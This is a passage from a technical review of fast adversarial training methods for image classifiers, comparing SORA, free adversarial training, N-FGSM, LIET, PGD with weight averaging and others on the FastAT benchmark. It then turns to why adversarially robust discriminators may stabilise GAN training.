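SORA gets $g'$ from the weight-update pass, as PertAlign does. That gradient arrives too late for the current minibatch, so SORA keeps a moving average of $v$ and uses it to set the next minibatch's step. It fixes $\alpha_0$ at 0.02 (about 5/255) and limits $\alpha^*$ to $2\epsilon$. For each entry, it then draws a separate step between zero and $\alpha^*$. It does not clip the perturbation to the radius.

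At a radius of 8, the limit applies whenever $v$ is above about 0.68. If $v$ falls to 0.2, the largest step shrinks from 16 to about 6. On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step for almost all of training, so the adaptive rule had little effect. On PathMNIST, the step changed continually, and SORA reached 35.54% under AutoAttack at a radius of 8. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it scored 18.56%, compared with 15.52% for N-FGSM, and its clean accuracy was almost eight points higher.

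SORA is attractive for a new dataset because it used the same settings in all these experiments and adds almost no computation. But these results for SORA, N-FGSM and LIET are all at a radius of 8, and methods that work at 8 can fail completely at 16.

### Do replay and stored perturbations prevent it?

Free adversarial training gives some protection against collapse. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM worked up to a radius of 6 and random-start FGSM up to 9, with 0% robust accuracy at 10. Free adversarial training with $m=8$ reached 45.90% robust accuracy at a radius of 8, but 0.00% at 16 in all five runs. On SVHN, it was already unstable at 8, where robust accuracy varied by 12 points between runs. At 12, all five networks predicted the same class for every image.

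The update rule may explain why replay helps at moderate radii. An entry of $\delta$ at $+\epsilon$ stays there if the next gradient has the same sign, but moves to zero if the sign flips. When gradients become less consistent, more entries are zero and the perturbation gets smaller. Andriushchenko and Flammarion recommend smaller perturbations for FGSM. At large radii this may not be enough, because each step still has the full length $\epsilon$.

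Stored perturbations show a similar limit. In Jia and colleagues' experiments at a radius of 8, reusing them prevented the collapse that occurred with random starts in a long run. At a radius of 16, the version that Zhao and colleagues tested, with momentum and its penalty on output differences, collapsed at epoch 12, one epoch earlier than random-start FGSM, and finished with less than 0.1% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding the penalty on outlier weights raised this to 22.21%, more than the same penalty achieved with random starts. Stored perturbations thus seem to improve robustness when something else prevents the collapse, but they do not prevent it on their own at large radii.

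## Comparing cheap methods on equal terms

The same fast method can score very differently in different papers. In 2024, Pan and colleagues listed 42.17% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 for free adversarial training with $m=8$ and 48.68% for PGD training. In their 2026 benchmark, Pan and Yao got 44.34% for free adversarial training and 44.33% for PGD. Free adversarial training is 6.5 points worse than PGD in the first paper, but in the second it is just as good and takes less than a third of the time. Both papers used a ResNet-18 and the same attack, so the difference must come from the training settings, and a fair comparison has to control them.

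### A procedure for a fair comparison

1. Use one network, one training set, one kind of cropping and flipping, and one optimiser for every method, with no extra images. Even a small change in weight decay can reverse the order of two methods.
2. Test at the radius the application needs. Several methods that work at 8 collapse at 16, and Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, report that the loss of clean accuracy gets worse as the radius grows.
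3. Compare methods at equal computation as well as equal epochs. A hundred epochs are 200 passes per image for FGSM but 800 for PGD-7. Include a PGD run that is short enough to take about as long as the fast methods, because an overlong PGD schedule accounted for most of free adversarial training's original advantage.
4. Set aside some training images before the first run. Use them to tune each method, with the same number of trials for each, and to choose which checkpoint (saved copy of the network) to test.
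5. Report the last checkpoint as well as the best. In Pan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 table, random-start FGSM has 46.14% under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint and 0.00% at its last, while FGSM-PGI has 48.97% and 48.76%.
6. Train with several random seeds and list every run. If a method collapses in one run out of four, three runs will all miss the problem 42% of the time, and ten runs 6% of the time.
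7. Attack the chosen networks with both PGD-50 and AutoAttack. On 10,000 test images, a score near 50% has a standard error of half a point, so very small differences mean little.
8. Measure training time and peak memory on the same GPU with nothing else running, and report them next to the accuracy.

This procedure ranks complete methods, but finding out which part of a method helps requires changing that part alone. Jia, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this for the starting perturbation in *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with one-step attacks that differed mainly in where they started, and left out FGSM-PGI's penalty on output differences. Accuracy under AutoAttack was between 41.29% and 42.37% with three kinds of random noise, 42.84% with ATTA's stored perturbations, and 43.26% with FGSM-PGI's. Each run took 51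 minutes. Reusing perturbations therefore added less than one percentage point over the best random start. Training a separate network to produce the starting perturbations raised accuracy to 47.91%, but that run took 83 minutes.

### The FastAT Benchmark

Pan and Yao's FastAT Benchmark follows most of this procedure. They reimplemented 19 fast methods and PGD training in one codebase and ran them on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet without extra or synthetic images. They used a ResNet-18 for the CIFAR datasets and the same network or a close variant for Tiny-ImageNet. They trained with every method for 100 epochs, using minibatches of 128 and the same learning-rate schedule, cropping and flipping.

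They held out 1,000 training images from each CIFAR dataset and 2,000 from Tiny-ImageNet. For each run they kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on those images, then tested it against PGD, AutoAttack and a newer attack called CR Attack. They repeated every run with three seeds and recorded GPU time and peak memory.

The tables below cover free adversarial training, PGD and six of the other methods. Three of these have not appeared earlier in this report. FGSM-RS-CS is random-start FGSM with a limit on how much the loss may change from one epoch to the next. NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. SSAT chooses a separate step length for each image along the FGSM direction. LIET, from *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination*, tries to keep label information out of the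 perturbations. The number after ± is the standard deviation over the three runs.

| CIFAR-10 | Clean | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Seconds | Memory, GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 75.20% | 48.83% | 44.34 ± 0.17% | 1,979 | 1.40 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 53.07% | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 1,941 | 1.39 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.54% | 53.12% | 48.64 ± 0.38% | 1,824 | 1.95 |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.72% | 55.82% | 49.89 ± 0.08% | 2,647 | 2.54 |
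| LIET | 80.68% | 55.97% | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 2,605 | 1.40 |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 54.63% | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 2,937 | 1.90 |
| SSAT | 84.80% | 51.46% | 38.33 ± 1.55% | 2,121 | 1.40 |
| PGD | 85.35% | 46.31% | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 6,954 | 1.30 |
| PGD, averaged weights | 82.36% | 54.17% | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 7,027 | 1.39 |

| Tiny-ImageNet | Clean | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Seconds | Memory, GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
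| Free | 36.06% | 19.81% | 13.51 ± 0.12% | 8,293 | 4.57 |
| N-FGSM | 47.50% | 25.22% | 18.79 ± 0.08% | 8,163 | 4.56 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 43.63% | 25.71% | 18.74 ± 0.11% | 10,000 | 6.64 |
| FGSM-PGI | 47.89% | 26.29% | 19.55 ± 0.11% | 11,200 | 18.57 |
| LIET | 44.80% | 26.52% | 19.88 ± 0.09% | 11,463 | 4.61 |
| NuAT | 26.63% | 15.08% | 10.20 ± 0.44% | 15,309 | 6.58 |
| SSAT | 59.82% | 17.55% | 11.94 ± 0.12% | 9,459 | 4.58 |
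| PGD | 51.37% | 22.78% | 17.04 ± 0.08% | 28,575 | 4.47 |
| PGD, averaged weights | 48.07% | 26.15% | 19.77 ± 0.16% | 28,573 | 4.56 |

Free adversarial training compares badly with N-FGSM, which takes about the same time and memory and has better clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 and the two datasets in the tables. On Tiny-ImageNet, N-FGSM's accuracy is 11 points higher on clean data and 5 points higher under AutoAttack. Free adversarial training's only advantage in these results is that its scores barely vary between seeds, but N-FGSM's robust accuracy is nearly as consistent. These results give no reason to choose free adversarial training for a new classifier, though N-FGSM also needs checking on unfamiliar data because it failed almost completely on PathMNIST.

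### Weight averaging and the two PGD rows

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network's weights, $\bar\theta$, and moves it slightly towards the current weights after every update:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar\theta + 0.0005\,\theta$$

Testing then uses the averaged copy. At this rate, the average covers roughly the last 2,000 updates, or about five epochs of CIFAR-10 with minibatches of 128.

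Pan and Yao write that they applied weight averaging to every method, yet their tables list PGD both with and without it. Peak memory use suggests that plain PGD is the exception. On CIFAR-10, PGD with averaging peaks at 1.39 GB, the same as FGSM, random-start FGSM and N-FGSM, while plain PGD peaks at 1.30 GB. PGD runs its attack steps one after another, so it should need the same memory as FGSM if everything else is equal. The 0.09 GB difference is about the size of two copies of a ResNet-18's weights, and the gap is almost the same on the other two datasets. PGD with averaging is therefore the right comparison for the fast methods.

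Whether the fast methods beat PGD depends on whether PGD uses averaging. On CIFAR-10, 15 of the 19 fast methods score higher than plain PGD under AutoAttack, but none scores higher than PGD with averaging. None does on CIFAR-100 either, where averaged PGD reaches 26.90% and the best fast method, LIET, reaches 26.64%. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET leads averaged PGD by 0.11 points, which is within the variation between seeds. Free adversarial training ties with plain PGD but trails averaged PGD by 6.2 points, close to the 6.5-point gap in the 2024 paper.

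Averaging raises PGD's robust accuracy by 6.2 points on CIFAR-10, 5.5 on CIFAR-100 and 2.7 on Tiny-ImageNet, and adds at most about 4% to the training time. It also lowers clean accuracy by 1.5 to 3.3 points. The gaps between most of the fast methods are smaller than the gap between PGD with and without averaging.

Applying weight averaging to every method avoids favoring any of them only if it helps them all equally. Pan and Yao apply it to all the methods they compare and argue that this gives none an advantage, but Jia and colleagues found in their 2023 comparison that it does not improve random-start FGSM. They attribute this to the average including weights trained on poor adversarial examples, and they fixed it by adding only sufficiently robust weights.

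Free adversarial training may also benefit less from averaging, for a different reason. With $m=8$ it makes eight updates per minibatch, so if the code averages after every update, 2,000 updates cover only about two thirds of one pass through CIFAR-10, compared with five passes for FGSM. The average then combines networks trained on much the same images. Running every method with and without averaging, as Pan and Yao did for PGD, would show how much each one gains.

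### Settings the benchmark leaves out

Neither the paper nor Pan and Yao's project page gives the replay count for free adversarial training. Anyone reproducing the result can look for it in the released code, which has a configuration file for each method.

The benchmark probably used $m=8$ for free adversarial training, though this is inferred from published numbers and not confirmed. Free adversarial training took almost as long as plain FGSM, which needed 1,996 seconds for 200 passes per image. It must therefore also have run roughly 200 passes per image, for example 25 trips through the data with $m=8$ or 100 with $m=2$. In Cheng and colleagues' runs with the same network and number of passes, $m=8$ came closest to the benchmark's 48.83% under PGD-50, while $m=2$ fell more than 20 points short. Pan and colleagues also used $m=8$ in 2024. With weight averaging, a somewhat lower $m$ could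 have reached the same score.

The paper doesn't give the number of attack steps in PGD training, but PGD took 3.5 times as long as FGSM. If an attack step takes about three quarters as long as an ordinary training step, as in the timings by Shafahi and colleagues, PGD used about seven steps. The paper also doesn't name the GPU model, so the ratios between training times are more useful than the times in seconds.

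A more important omission is a low-compute PGD baseline. All methods run for 100 epochs, which gives PGD several times the computation of FGSM, and the benchmark includes neither PGD-2 nor PGD with fewer epochs. PGD-2 did well against GradAlign at a radius of 8, so PGD-2 with weight averaging might compete with LIET and FGSM-PGI at a similar training time, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

Pan and Yao also helped design two of the methods they tested, LIET and the universal-perturbation method FGSM-UAP, and one of the attacks they tested with, CR Attack. They presumably know how to tune their own methods better than the others. Some differences between datasets do look like the result of poor settings. NuAT has the best AutoAttack score of any fast method on CIFAR-10 but the worst on Tiny-ImageNet, at 10.20%. In the 2024 paper, it scored 16.85% on Tiny-ImageNet at its best checkpoint.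 The code is public, and the rankings will be more trustworthy once independent researchers have rerun the benchmark.

### When PGD overstates robustness

On CIFAR-10, SSAT has 51.46% accuracy under PGD-50, 2.6 points more than free adversarial training. Under AutoAttack it has 38.33%, six points less than free adversarial training, so someone who tested only with PGD would choose the wrong method.

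Almost every method scores lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-50. In the CIFAR-10 table the drop is usually between two and six points, but for SSAT it is 13. The 2024 paper, which calls SSAT FGSM-CKPT, reports a similar drop, from 50.55% under PGD-50 to 38.58% under AutoAttack. Accuracy was 41.66% under the C&W attack, which compares the network's raw outputs for the right and wrong classes instead of using the usual loss. Changing the loss therefore accounts for about three quarters of the drop. This suggests that SSAT networks give misleading gradients for the usual loss, and that more steps of ordinary PGD would not expose the weakness.

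PGD accuracy can also be misleading in less extreme cases. On CIFAR-10, LIET's accuracy is 1.8 points higher than averaged PGD's under PGD-50 but 0.5 points lower under AutoAttack. Because Pan and Yao choose checkpoints by PGD-10 accuracy, they may pick a poor one for a method whose PGD scores are inflated. Running a short attack with a different loss on the held-out images would help guard against this and take little compute.

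CR Attack adds little to these comparisons. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* introduced it as a faster and more successful alternative to AutoAttack. It lets the perturbation temporarily exceed the radius during the search. In the benchmark, its scores are nearly always within 0.2 points of AutoAttack's. In the two cases with a large difference, AutoAttack found more adversarial examples. One was ELLE, a method that penalises nonlinearity, which averaged 39.77% on CIFAR-10 under CR Attack but 32.46% under AutoAttack. Developers could therefore use CR Attack for quick checks during development and AutoAttack for the final score.

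None of these scores measures the danger that an adversarially trained model poses to other networks. In December 2025, *Defense That Attacks* reported that attacks transfer better when they are made on adversarially trained models. Those attacks cut the average accuracy of other adversarially trained models to 13.16%, compared with 48.09% for attacks made on ordinary models.

### What each method gives up

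Pan and Yao describe a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy on all three datasets. It is clearest on Tiny-ImageNet, where SSAT has the highest clean accuracy, 59.82%, and one of the lowest AutoAttack scores. Compared with SSAT, averaged PGD is almost 12 points lower in clean accuracy and almost 8 points higher under AutoAttack.

The pattern is weaker on CIFAR-10. GAT, which like NuAT penalises differences between outputs, reaches 85.10% clean accuracy and 49.15% under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy is 2.7 points higher than that of averaged PGD, and its accuracy under attack is only 1.3 points lower. But this good balance does not carry over to Tiny-ImageNet, where GAT falls to 11.33% under AutoAttack.

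A small gain in robustness can also come with a large loss in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, LIET beats FGSM-PGI by 0.35 points under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy is 50.47%, compared with 56.61% for FGSM-PGI. Most users with enough memory for FGSM-PGI would prefer it in this case.

Memory matters more as images get larger. On Tiny-ImageNet, FGSM-PGI needs 18.57 GB and N-FGSM needs 4.56 GB. The extra 14 GB is nearly three times the size of a full set of perturbations, but the formulas for FGSM-PGI require storing only two arrays of that size, so a more careful implementation could probably save several gigabytes. FGSM-UAP, which shares perturbations among images, needs only 4.58 GB and reaches 18.90% robust accuracy, about 0.7 points below FGSM-PGI.

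Some methods that run quickly on small images lose that advantage on larger ones. GradAlign took 5,612 seconds on CIFAR-10, less than PGD. On Tiny-ImageNet it took 35,944 seconds, about a quarter longer than PGD, and scored 17.87% under AutoAttack, nearly two percentage points lower than averaged PGD.

Small differences in time are not reliable. FGSM-RS-CS finished CIFAR-10 in 1,824 seconds and random-start FGSM in 1,902, even though FGSM-RS-CS does everything random-start FGSM does and more. Pan and Yao call a method Pareto-optimal if no other method is both faster and more robust. On Tiny-ImageNet, plain FGSM meets this definition because it finished 54 seconds before N-FGSM in a run of more than two hours. That is not a good reason to choose it, since it was almost four points less robust.

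An average can also hide a failed run. ELLE's AutoAttack score on CIFAR-10 is 32.46%, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. Three runs with those statistics could be two at about 47% and one at about 3%, none of them near the average. Random-start FGSM's score of 43.09 ± 5.33% could come from two runs near 46% and one near 37%. Anyone using such a method should expect to discard some runs and include them in the method's total training time.

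A method's clean accuracy can vary much more than its robustness. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation for N-FGSM is 2.34 points in clean accuracy and 0.41 points in AutoAttack score.

### Choosing for three budgets

If a CIFAR-10 run has to finish in about 2,000 seconds on the benchmark's hardware, FGSM-RS-CS is the best choice, with 48.64% accuracy under AutoAttack. It also leads the two-pass methods on CIFAR-100. N-FGSM is 0.9 points behind on CIFAR-10 but is simpler to implement. On Tiny-ImageNet, N-FGSM is the better choice, because FGSM-RS-CS takes 23% longer and is no more robust. LIET takes 40% longer than N-FGSM there and gains 1.1 points under AutoAttack, but loses 2.7 points of clean accuracy. All of these runs need a PGD check after each epoch.

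An 8 GB GPU cannot run FGSM-PGI on Tiny-ImageNet as Pan and Yao implemented it. LIET needs only 4.61 GB and is slightly more robust. Someone who cares more about clean accuracy could use FGSM-UAP, which reaches 49.39% on clean images, compared with LIET's 44.80%, but is one point less accurate under AutoAttack. On a 4 GB GPU, changing the method will not help, because even plain PGD needs 4.47 GB. Smaller minibatches would help, but the learning rate might then need retuning.

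On CIFAR-10, PGD with weight averaging has the highest AutoAttack score, 50.49%. NuAT scores within 0.4 points of it using 42% of the training time, and LIET within 0.5 points using 37%. If robustness is the priority and only one final model is needed, the extra time for PGD is probably worthwhile, since averaged PGD also has higher clean accuracy than either. For a project with dozens of training runs, it is sensible to use LIET during development and run averaged PGD once at the end to check how much LIET gives up. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET matches averaged PGD's AutoAttack score using 40% of the training time, but its clean accuracy is 3.3 points lower.

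The saved time could also be used to train a larger network. Pan and Yao kept the network fixed, so they did not test whether a large network trained with LIET would beat a small one trained with PGD. At a radius of 16, where many fast methods collapse, averaged PGD is the safer starting point.

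## Why a robust discriminator may help a GAN

The argument for making a GAN's discriminator robust is that the generator can otherwise end up attacking it. The generator learns only from the discriminator's gradient, so if tiny changes to an image sharply raise the discriminator's output, the generator can improve its score by adding faint patterns that make the image no more realistic. The discriminator then learns to reject those patterns, the generator finds others, and these updates to both networks don't improve the images. If small changes barely affected the discriminator's output, the generator would have to make larger ones, which are more likely to be real improvements.

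Li, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *A New Perspective on Stabilizing GANs training*, searched during training for pairs of generated images that were no more than 0.1 apart but that the discriminator classified differently. On CIFAR-10, a large and fluctuating share of the generated images belonged to such pairs. They also attacked the discriminator of a simple GAN trained on MNIST. PGD needed only 3.2 steps on average to change the discriminator's classification of a generated image, compared with 37 after the discriminator was trained on perturbed images.

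Discriminators are therefore easy to fool, but this doesn't prove that fooling them slows the generator down. In an ideal GAN, the discriminator ends up giving every image a probability of one half of being real, so even a harmless fluctuation can change its classification.

Work on ordinary classifiers gives some indirect support. *On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers* (2021) hypothesizes that adversarial training makes a classifier's input gradients point towards regions where real data are dense. If the same holds for discriminators, a robust one would give the generator better directions as well as steadier ones.

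### What training on the worst perturbation penalises

For small perturbations, adversarial training is nearly the same as ordinary training with a penalty on the input gradient. The derivation is short if we measure perturbations by Euclidean length. Let $L(x)$ be the discriminator's loss on an image $x$, with the weights held fixed.

1. For a small $\delta$, a first-order expansion gives $L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\nabla_x L(x)\cdot\delta$.
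2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $\nabla_x L\cdot\delta$ is at most $\|\nabla_x L\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2$, and therefore at most $\epsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_2$.
3. The perturbation $\delta=\epsilon\,\nabla_x L/\|\nabla_x L\|_2$, which points straight along the gradient, reaches this limit.

Together these give

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta)\ \approx\ L(x)+\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_2$$

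*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) derives the same result for other measures of perturbation size. If $\epsilon$ limits the change to each pixel, as in FGSM, the penalty is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Training on clean and attacked copies in equal parts halves the penalty.

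For a discriminator, the penalty also depends on how confident the network is. Let $s(x)$ be its raw output, which is high for images that look real, so that the probability it reports is $\sigma(s)$. Its loss on a generated image is $\log(1+e^{s})$, and the penalty becomes

$$\epsilon\,\sigma(s)\,\|\nabla_x s(x)\|_2$$

The last factor is the local Lipschitz constant of the raw output at $x$. Because of the factor $\sigma(s)$, an image that the discriminator assigns a 1% chance of being real gets one fiftieth of the weight of an image at 50%. Adversarial training therefore constrains the discriminator least on the fakes it rejects most confidently, which make up most of the fakes early in training.

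### Where the approximation fails

The first-order result ignores curvature. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most $\beta$, the approximation can be wrong by up to $\beta\epsilon^2/2$. Suppose the loss along one direction is $L(x)+0.1\delta+25\delta^2$ and the radius is 0.1. The first-order approximation gives a rise of 0.01, but the true rise is 0.26. A network trained only to have small gradients at the training images could therefore still have a steep loss close to them. The same approximation fails in classifiers during catastrophic overfitting.

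ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their gradient can change abruptly from one linear region to the next. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) proves that a version of PGD training is exactly equivalent to a norm penalty, but only if every allowed perturbation stays within one linear region. The paper concludes that neither penalising the input gradient nor training on one-step attacks protects enough against iterative attacks.

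Experimental results differ on how much this matters. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the first-order term dominated in practice and that a gradient penalty helped even against iterative attacks. The type of network may explain some of the difference. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Wang, 2024) found that a gradient penalty works well only with smooth activation functions. With them, it reached 52% robust accuracy on ImageNet using 60% of the computation of PGD-3 training, which reached 56%.

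Conversely, adversarial perturbations can help limit how fast a discriminator's output changes. Terjék (2019), in *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization*, used them to find where the output exceeds this limit, then penalised those violations directly. Earlier attempts at such a direct penalty had mostly been impractical.

### Robustness on average gives a steadier objective

Zhou and Krähenbühl (2019), in *Don't Let Your Discriminator Be Fooled*, made the argument for robust discriminators precise. They write the generator's objective as the score of the best discriminator against it:

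$$\ell(G)=\max_{s}\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[f(-s(x))\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[f(s(G(z)))\big]\Big\}$$

The original GAN loss corresponds to $f(t)=-\log(1+e^{t})$. Other choices of $f$ give the least-squares GAN (LSGAN) and the Wasserstein GAN (WGAN). The WGAN trains on the raw scores and limits how fast they can change.

They call a discriminator robust in expectation if, for every way of shifting the generated images by perturbations $u(z)$ within the radius,

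$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\big|s(G(z))-s(G(z)+u(z))\big|<\kappa$$

This condition is much weaker than the usual Lipschitz constraint in a WGAN, which applies to every pair of images. Here the discriminator's output only has to be stable on average and near the images that the generator currently makes.

Their theorem states that such a discriminator makes the objective robust too:

$$|\ell(G)-\ell(G+u)|<C\kappa$$

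where $C$ is the average slope of $f$, which is below 1 for the original loss and exactly 1 for the Wasserstein loss. The proof compares two generators while keeping the discriminator fixed:

1. Take the best discriminator for $G$, and keep it while every generated image shifts by $u(z)$.
2. This discriminator may not be the best one for the shifted images, so $\ell(G+u)$ is at least as high as the score it gets on them.
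3. The difference $\ell(G)-\ell(G+u)$ is therefore at most the drop in that one discriminator's score. The terms for real images cancel, because neither the discriminator nor the real images have changed.
4. Only the change on generated images remains, and robustness limits that to $C\kappa$.
5. Repeating the argument from the best discriminator for $G+u$ gives the same limit in the other direction.

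The proof requires both of these best discriminators to be robust, so the theorem applies to a game in which the discriminator is restricted to robust functions. It doesn't imply that training becomes steady whenever the current discriminator passes a robustness test.

To train such a discriminator, Zhou and Krähenbühl subtract $\lambda\rho$ from its objective, where

$$\rho=\mathbb{E}_{z}\max_{\|v\|\le\epsilon}\big(s(G(z))-s(G(z)+v)\big)^2$$

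They call this adversarial regularisation. It resembles TRADES more than ordinary adversarial training, because the main loss still uses clean images and the perturbed ones are used only for comparison. To first order, $\rho$ is $\epsilon^2$ times the average squared gradient of $s$. Because $\rho$ has no factor $\sigma(s)$, it also constrains the discriminator on fakes that the discriminator confidently rejects.

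A second theorem shows how the weight $\lambda$ controls robustness. With the original loss, a discriminator that outputs zero for every image has $\rho=0$ and a score of $-2\log 2\approx-1.39$. The best regularised discriminator must score at least this high after the penalty, and its score before the penalty cannot exceed zero, so $\lambda\rho\le1.39$. The average change in its output is then at most $\sqrt{1.39/\lambda}$, which is 1.18 for $\lambda=1$ and 0.118 for $\lambda=100$. The argument doesn't cover the Wasserstein loss, whose score can exceed zero. It also assumes the exact worst perturbation, while the main experiments approximated it with a single gradient step.

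### The one-dimensional case

Zhou and Krähenbühl illustrate the theory with the Dirac-GAN, a GAN small enough to solve by hand. All the real data sit at the point 0. The generator has one parameter $\theta$ and always outputs the point $\theta$. The discriminator, $s(x)=\psi x$, also has one parameter, $\psi$.

If $\psi$ is unbounded, the discriminator can separate the two points perfectly whenever $\theta\neq0$. With the original loss, the generator's objective is then $-0.69$ everywhere except at $\theta=0$, where it drops to $-1.39$. The objective is the same at a distance of 0.001 as at a distance of 2, so it gives the generator no direction to move in.

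A shift of size $\epsilon$ changes $s$ by at most $|\psi|\epsilon$, so making the discriminator robust amounts to requiring $|\psi|\le k$ for some limit $k$. The objective becomes

$$\ell(\theta)=-\log 2-\log\big(1+e^{-k|\theta|}\big)$$

which falls steadily as $\theta$ approaches 0. At $\theta=2$, its slope is 0.12 with $k=1$, but only about 0.00000002 with $k=10$. The more robust discriminator gives a useful gradient at a distance where the other gives almost none.

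Most of this flatness would disappear if the generator maximised the log-probability that its output is real, as Goodfellow and colleagues recommended. The slope at $\theta=2$ would then be 0.88 with $k=1$ and 10 with $k=10$. With this loss, robustness prevents overly large gradients rather than vanishing gradients.

Zhou and Krähenbühl also trained both parameters from a starting value of 1. Training did not converge without regularisation. With a hard limit on the discriminator, it came within some distance of the solution, and a tighter limit brought it closer. It converged with adversarial regularisation.

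The formula suggests why the hard limit isn't enough. The objective has a kink at $\theta=0$, where the slope jumps from $-k/2$ to $k/2$ instead of shrinking to zero, so steps of a fixed size will probably keep overshooting. *Smoothness and Stability in GANs* (Chu, Minami and Fukumizu, 2020) works out what is needed to rule out such kinks. The discriminator's output and gradient must both change at a limited rate from one image to another, and the gradient must also change at a limited rate as the distribution of generated images moves. The generator must meet two similar conditions. If all of these hold, gradient descent with a small enough step brings the slope of the objective to zero.

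A robust discriminator helps satisfy only the condition on the output. Chu and colleagues also assume that the discriminator reaches its optimum before every generator update, which real training does not achieve. The theory therefore explains how a fragile discriminator can disrupt training, but it doesn't guarantee that a real GAN with a robust discriminator will converge.

### How much image quality improved

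Zhou and Krähenbühl compared four kinds of regularisation on CIFAR-10, tuning the settings for each combination of loss and method. Robust feature matching, a variant of their method, compares the activations of the discriminator's last hidden layer instead of its final output. The table gives the FID, where lower is better.

| Loss | None | Random noise | Gradient penalty | Adversarial regularisation | Robust feature matching |
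|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.25 | 32.28 | 30.22 | 24.06 | 24.50 |
| Least squares | 32.03 | 32.89 | 29.72 | 27.42 | 25.22 |
| Wasserstein | 41.58 | 49.80 | 26.20 | 28.42 | 24.90 |

With the original loss, adversarial regularisation lowered the FID by 10.2 points and a gradient penalty lowered it by 4.0. With the Wasserstein loss, the gradient penalty did better than adversarial regularisation. Random noise helped little or made results worse, which suggests that the direction of the perturbation matters on this dataset.

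However, results on CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities' faces, suggest that much of the benefit came from adding noise to the discriminator's input, which doesn't require an attack. With the original loss, adversarial regularisation reduced the FID from 34.63 to 12.04, but random noise alone reduced it to 14.23, about 90% of the same improvement. With the least-squares loss, random noise did slightly better than adversarial regularisation, at 14.06 against 15.60.

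Stronger attacks didn't produce better images either. With the original loss on CIFAR-10, adversarial regularisation reached an FID of 26.00 using PGD, compared with 24.06 using one normalised gradient step and 23.94 using FGSM. PGD's extra attack steps also made training slower.

The method looks best when the other settings are poor. Zhou and Krähenbühl drew 55 random combinations of loss, batch size, learning rate and network design, and trained a GAN four ways with each. Robust feature matching gave the lowest FID in 37 cases, the gradient penalty in 11, random noise in 6 and no regularisation in 1.

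Li and colleagues later ran both of Zhou and Krähenbühl's methods using the public code and found much smaller gains. With the original loss on CIFAR-10, adversarial regularisation lowered the FID only from 30.20 to 29.37, while a gradient penalty lowered it to 27.80. The gradient penalty beat both robust methods with all three losses. With the least-squares loss, both robust methods were worse than no regularisation.

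Li and colleagues were promoting their own method, which scored 26.98 with the original loss, so they had less reason to tune its rivals. But their unregularised GAN was also about four points better than the original one, with a lower learning rate and different momentum settings. Some of the ten-point gain in 2019 may therefore have come from compensating for poor settings in the baseline, so anyone trying the method should tune the plain GAN first.

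### Rob-GAN

In *Rob-GAN*, Liu and Hsieh (2019) used full adversarial training inside a GAN, rather than adding a penalty as Zhou and Krähenbühl did. They aimed to improve both networks at once. The attacks should make the discriminator more useful for training the generator, and the generated images should give the discriminator more data to become robust on.

Rob-GAN is a conditional GAN, in which the generator receives a class label as well as noise and has to make an image of that class. It builds on AC-GAN, whose discriminator has two outputs, one for whether the image is real and one for its class. Before each discriminator update, PGD perturbs the real images, but not the generated ones, within a limit on the change to each pixel.

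This choice doesn't match the theory well. Zhou and Krähenbühl's theorem requires robustness around generated images, because that is where the generator gets its gradient. Robustness around real images may carry over to generated images once the two look similar, but they don't early in training. In a test by Li and colleagues with a different attack, perturbing only real images improved the FID on CIFAR-10 from 19.75 to 19.48, perturbing only generated images improved it to 19.64, and perturbing both improved it to 17.93.

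Liu and Hsieh also changed the loss. In AC-GAN, both networks are rewarded when the discriminator assigns the right class to an image, whether real or generated. When the generator makes a bad image of a dog, the discriminator must still learn to classify it as a dog, which gives it uninformative gradients. Rob-GAN splits the classification term. The discriminator learns classes only from real images, and the generator is rewarded when the discriminator assigns the intended class to a generated image. With the original AC-GAN loss, the generator often ignores its noise input and produces the same image for a given label. The split loss also produced less distorted images.

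The main test used 143 classes of ImageNet at two resolutions. Liu and Hsieh trained with and without the attack, and with the old and new loss, to separate the effect of the attack from that of the loss. With the new loss, adding the attack made the Inception Score rise much faster and end higher. They report that convergence was three to seven times faster. SN-GAN, a strong conditional GAN that limits the discriminator's Lipschitz constant by rescaling each layer's weights, scored 11.5 at 64 pixels and 28.2 at 128 pixels. Rob-GAN passed those scores within 25 and 50 epochs, respectively.

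The Inception Score may favour Rob-GAN in this comparison. The score is higher for images that a classifier recognises with confidence, and Rob-GAN trains its generator to make images that its own classifier recognises. Zhong, Liu and Hsieh (2020) measured both scores in *Improving the Speed and Quality of GAN by Adversarial Training*.

| Dataset | SN-GAN, IS | Rob-GAN, IS | SN-GAN, FID | Rob-GAN, FID |
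|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7.47 | 6.95 | 14.59 | 20.75 |
| ImageNet, 143 classes, 64 pixels | 10.70 | 24.62 | 29.70 | 14.64 |
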